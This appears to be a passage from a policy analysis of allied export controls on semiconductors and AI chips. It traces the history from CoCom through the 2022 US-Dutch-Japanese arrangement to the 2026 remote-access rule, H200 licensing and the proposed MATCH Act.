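The ETSR's main weakness is its breadth. Different officials usually handle export licences, foreign takeovers and factory subsidies under different laws, and in Europe some of the relevant powers belong to the European Commission. Lewis warns that the more general a proposal is, the less likely it is to succeed. He proposes that the American president announce a new regime, then immediately publish a formal plan covering membership, meetings and topics.

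A wide mandate also makes it harder to separate security from commerce. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* uses "mission creep" to describe how governments have turned export controls into a general economic weapon, which they often use alone and even bargain over in trade deals. Benson and Mouradian's best reply is that governments already mix these policies and would do so more coherently together. That may be true, but it is a better argument for regular talks on industrial policy than for making every export control depend on those talks. Wolf and Weinstein's plan to begin with one agreed set of controls is safer.

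### Lessons from CoCom

CoCom had friendlier members and a clearer enemy than any new body would have, but controlled technology still reached the Soviet Union. In the 1980s American investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

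Controls can be useful even when they leak. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. Discipline weakened in the 1970s as members requested thousands of exceptions a year.

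The scope of controls also widened, partly because Soviet civilian industry supported the military. In 1976 the Bucy Report, a Pentagon study, recommended controlling manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. It suggested controlling even widespread commercial use of computers, because such use improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. That reasoning could justify controlling almost any useful machine. A body with "economic security" in its name would face the same temptation to widen its controls, so it would need a strict test for adding items and would have to remove old ones regularly.

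China makes the task harder. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' overall trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Allies also differ more about the danger. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, while Japan has a territorial dispute with it.

CoCom's history does support Benson on timing, though, because its decisions applied to all members at the same time. The recent controls on China came through separate negotiations, and the United States announced its rules before its partners did. Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines. A new regime could at least let its members start their controls on the same date.

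## Can a small group of allies control advanced chips and AI?

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands can keep most of the best chipmaking machines out of China, because their companies dominate the market. Finished chips are harder to control, since companies can redesign, divert or rent them, and AI software is even harder. The arrangement also lasts only as long as the three governments agree. Since 2025 the US government has approved some chip sales to China, while Congress has considered forcing allies to sell China fewer machines.

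### The October 7 controls

On 7 October 2022 BIS issued rules intended to hold back Chinese AI. Some of them restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for AI and supercomputers. Others restricted the machines, parts and expertise that China would need to make advanced chips itself. BIS counted a chip as advanced if it was one of the following:

- a logic chip, which does the calculating, of the 16 nm generation or better
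- DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, of the 18 nm generation or better
- NAND, which provides long-term storage, with 128 or more layers

In CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, Allen and Benson explain how BIS applied these limits to equipment. Eleven types of machine are useful only for making advanced chips, and BIS presumes that it will refuse a licence to sell one to a Chinese company. Many other machines can make both older and advanced chips, and exporters need a licence for those only if the factory makes advanced chips. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could therefore buy such a machine for a factory making 28 nm chips, but not for one making 14 nm chips.

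Earlier American controls had mostly depended on who the buyer was or how the buyer planned to use the goods, but many of the new ones covered China as a whole. Benson attributes the change to civil-military fusion, which had convinced American officials that they could no longer tell military customers from civilian ones. In Allen's collection, Benson and Mouradian compare the new approach to American policy towards the Warsaw Pact under CoCom.

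The foreign direct product rule extended some of these limits to goods made outside the United States. Washington claims authority over a foreign product if its maker used American machinery or technology, even if the product contains no American parts. For example, if a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip because it uses American machines. The United States had already used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, and TSMC and Samsung stopped making chips for Huawei.

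Accounts differ on whether the 2022 version also covered Dutch machines. Benson wrote that it required an American licence to sell extreme ultraviolet machines with American inputs to China. Francesca Ghiretti and Antonia Hmaidi, also writing in Allen's collection, say that the United States did not at first apply the rule to chipmaking equipment. Their reading fits better with the months American officials then spent persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to act, which would have been less necessary if American law had already covered their companies' machines.

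### Why the Netherlands and Japan mattered

In *Bargaining Chips*, a January 2023 article for *The Diplomat*, Benson warned that the US controls were unlikely to succeed in the long run without other producers such as the Netherlands and Japan. Foreign firms could build supply chains without American parts and take the orders that American suppliers lost. Some companies expected the controls to lose their effect within a year and a half if allies didn't join. Among American suppliers, Lam Research expected the controls to reduce its 2023 revenue by about $2.5 billion, and KLA expected to lose nearly $900 million. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called acting alone a "down payment" to show allies that Washington would bear costs too.

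Dutch and Japanese firms previously had little reason to compete with American ones in several types of equipment, because developing a rival machine would have cost billions and won only a small share of the market. Once American firms had to leave part of the Chinese market, that investment might have paid off. Allen and Benson estimated in their CSIS paper that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The Netherlands and Japan also had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, so they could deny China equipment that the United States did not make.

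The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but did not publish it, partly because they feared Chinese retaliation. Each then relied on its own rules.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 October 2022 | March 2023 | 8 March 2023 |
| Restricted | Advanced AI chips, and the machines, parts and expertise to make advanced chips | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including immersion lithography machines | Certain advanced chipmaking equipment, including deep ultraviolet lithography machines |
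| Named China | Yes | No | No |

Dutch exporters have needed the new licences since 1 September 2023. Benson and Mouradian call the result a "mini-regime" of three unilateral policy changes. The arrangement took less than a year and needed no vote in Wassenaar, where they thought Russia was almost certain to block the Dutch controls. But the governments' unpublished understanding gives each of them little power over the others, and any of them can loosen its own rules.

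### Gaps in the arrangement

Benson and Mouradian identified most of the arrangement's weaknesses in 2023. The Dutch and Japanese rules do not target a particular country, so they require licences without committing either government to refuse sales to China. Japan also places fewer restrictions on its citizens abroad, so a Japanese engineer may be free to service equipment in an advanced Chinese factory, work for which an American would need a licence. Such an engineer can bring to China much of the know-how that the equipment controls are meant to keep out.

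South Korea did not join. Samsung and SK Hynix had more than 70 per cent of the world market for DRAM in 2021, and Samsung supplied memory for Nvidia's A100, an AI chip that the United States had restricted. Both companies have large factories in China, which they could keep supplying with American equipment under one-year waivers from Washington. China and Hong Kong together buy about 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports, according to Yeon in Allen's collection. When China banned the American company Micron's chips from critical infrastructure in May 2023, Washington urged the Korean firms not to take Micron's place. A South Korean vice-minister replied that the decision was up to the companies.

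Customers can also escape the controls by "designing out" American parts, as satellite makers did in the 1990s. Huawei announced its own software for designing chips above 14 nm, and China's largest producer of silicon wafers planned to quadruple its capacity to 1.2 million wafers a month. Benson and Mouradian add that as American firms lose sales in China, the US government learns less about what Chinese industry can do.

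Nvidia kept selling in China by slowing the connection between its A100 chips and marketing the result as the A800, which fell outside U.S. export limits. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025). In October 2023 the United States widened its controls to cover many more chips and machines. BIS could close this gap within a year because Nvidia is an American company, but it would have needed Dutch or Japanese help to close a similar gap in lithography.

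China retaliated by requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium from August 2023. It had over 86 per cent of the world's capacity for low-purity gallium and over 67 per cent for refined germanium. Benson and Mouradian thought that other countries could expand production fairly easily and that the move was mostly a "warning shot". That now looks too relaxed, because in October 2025 China copied an American method of control by adopting rare-earth rules that also covered some transactions abroad. Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its own restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the Chinese trade scholar Cui thinks Beijing was responding in kind.

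Cloud access to controlled chips remained a problem for longer. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) described Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

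That month the United States issued a rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Tang, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. Sellers also face additional licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion.

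The rule came more than three years after Benson and Mouradian warned of the problem. It shows a limit of mini-regimes. A group of producers can control who buys a lithography machine, but chips end up in many countries that make no advanced equipment. Singapore and Malaysia are outside both Wassenaar and the three-country arrangement, yet their customs officers and investigators may determine whether a control on Nvidia chips works.

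### What chip controls can do for AI governance

Chip controls limit how much computing power a developer can get. Training a large model takes many chips working together for weeks or months, and serving millions of users takes many more. The controls have had some effect on chip production in China, where *Texas National Security Review*'s *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips. These are signs of delay, but they do not show how far the controls have set back Chinese AI models.

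The controls do little to regulate how anyone builds or uses AI. They require no safety tests for Chinese or American models, and they do not stop a Chinese developer from training a dangerous system on chips it already has. They also do not apply to models that developers have posted online. More efficient training methods would let developers do more with the same number of chips.

The remote-access rule could be more useful for governing AI, since it requires data centres to find out who is using their chips. Governments would need that information to supervise the training of very large models. But knowing who a customer is does not reveal what they are training, and the United States wrote the rule to keep computing power from its rivals. Supervising AI developers would require different laws and agreement among more countries than those that make chipmaking machines.

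### Rewards for matching controls

On 6 September 2024 BIS tried a wider and looser form of cooperation. It created a licence exception that let companies export certain emerging technologies to countries with equivalent controls without individual licences. The exception covered 24 technologies, including some used in quantum computing and advanced chips. Junusova and Reinsch report in their CSIS commentary that Japan, Australia and nine European countries were eligible for at least some of them.

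Several allies had already adopted or updated their own lists that year. The Netherlands expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment the day after the American announcement, and Japan expanded its list a day later. These countries could act together without getting Russia's consent, signing an agreement or naming China.

Junusova and Reinsch describe the system as a de facto multilateral regime. It resembles a set of mini-regimes, since a country could qualify for quantum computers without qualifying for chip technology. Its main weakness as a regime is that Washington decided whose controls counted as equivalent. An ally had no vote on the American list and no assurance that a later administration would keep the offer open. Junusova and Reinsch also warn that if partners do not adopt equivalent controls, the United States might return to "long-arm" measures, meaning rules that apply in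 other countries.

In September 2025, the European Commission expanded the EU's common control list to include items that Russia had blocked in Wassenaar, such as quantum computers, advanced chips and equipment for making and testing chips. The expanded list took effect that November.

A common list makes it harder for goods to leave the EU through a member state with looser rules, but it does less to protect individual governments from outside pressure. Ghiretti and Hmaidi warned in 2023 that a single state negotiating with Washington has less bargaining power and is an easier target for Chinese retaliation. Alexander De Croo, then Belgium's prime minister, said that American deals with individual countries left them open to "bullying". Even with the EU list, national governments still decide on licences, so the Dutch government decides on those for ASML.

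### Washington turns to bilateral deals

In 2025 the American government began to treat export controls as part of its trade bargaining. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* (2025) describes them as evolving from a narrow security tool into a broader trade instrument, and as a key sticking point in that summer's talks with China. CSIS notes in its paper on the export control arms race that governments had previously adjusted controls in response to new threats or technical change, rather than using them as bargaining chips.

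Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running AI models, became the main example. After a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on the way to China, and the importer paid a 25 per cent tariff.

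The United States approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records label the chips "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many arrived. Beijing then became the main obstacle when it restricted H200 imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips piled up in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In mid-November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

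### Congress and the allies' machines

Many members of Congress want stricter controls. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for AI chip sales to China and have the Commerce Department track chips to prevent diversion. The most important bill for allies is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. According to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), it would give countries such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to bring their controls on China into line with Washington's. If they did not, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself.

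Lawmakers are trying to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill before the end of 2026. Congress had not held the final vote by 5 December (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). The Dutch news agency ANP expected a vote in mid-December and saw almost no chance that the measure would fail while it remained tied to defence spending (Dagblad010, 2026, *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML*).

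China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and 葉 reports a JPMorgan estimate that the US chip export control bill could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. The bill would also affect Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to Reuters' *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed the Dutch position two days earlier, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

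Selling China chips while withholding the machines that make them can be a coherent policy, because a company that buys Nvidia chips remains dependent on an American supplier, whereas one with good lithography machines can eventually make its own. But Nvidia gains customers under this policy while ASML loses them. The United States is asking Dutch ministers to give up sales for the sake of security, even though it has licensed hundreds of thousands of AI chips for the same market.

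### Benson's reading in October 2025

Benson told Institut Montaigne that for most of the twentieth century, countries had broadly agreed on which technologies to control. That consensus had faded, and Benson expected Washington's preference for one-on-one talks to lead to more American rules that applied abroad, often with little time for partners to prepare. The remote-access rule fits that forecast, as would the MATCH Act if it passed.

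The interview also gave two practical reasons to doubt that American policy would be consistent. BIS had 218 people for about 30,000 licence applications, or nearly 140 each, and political appointees were making decisions that technical staff used to make. The November 2026 rule supports the second point, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to BIS's announcement.

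Benson advised Europe to recognise that neither the United States nor China could produce the advanced technology it needs without European suppliers. Benson thought the European Commission had not made enough use of this dependence. ASML is the obvious example, and two of its key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Benson also wanted Europe to prepare its response to Chinese retaliation in advance, and to seek formal assurances from the three American companies that dominate its cloud market.

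Europe would find this leverage hard to use against Washington. ASML's machines contain American software and components, which may give the United States a legal claim over them under the foreign direct product rule. Withholding machines from American chipmakers would also hurt ASML and slow the production of chips that European companies buy. So far, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said the Netherlands will ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passes it. Šefčovič has offered closer coordination "on an equal footing".
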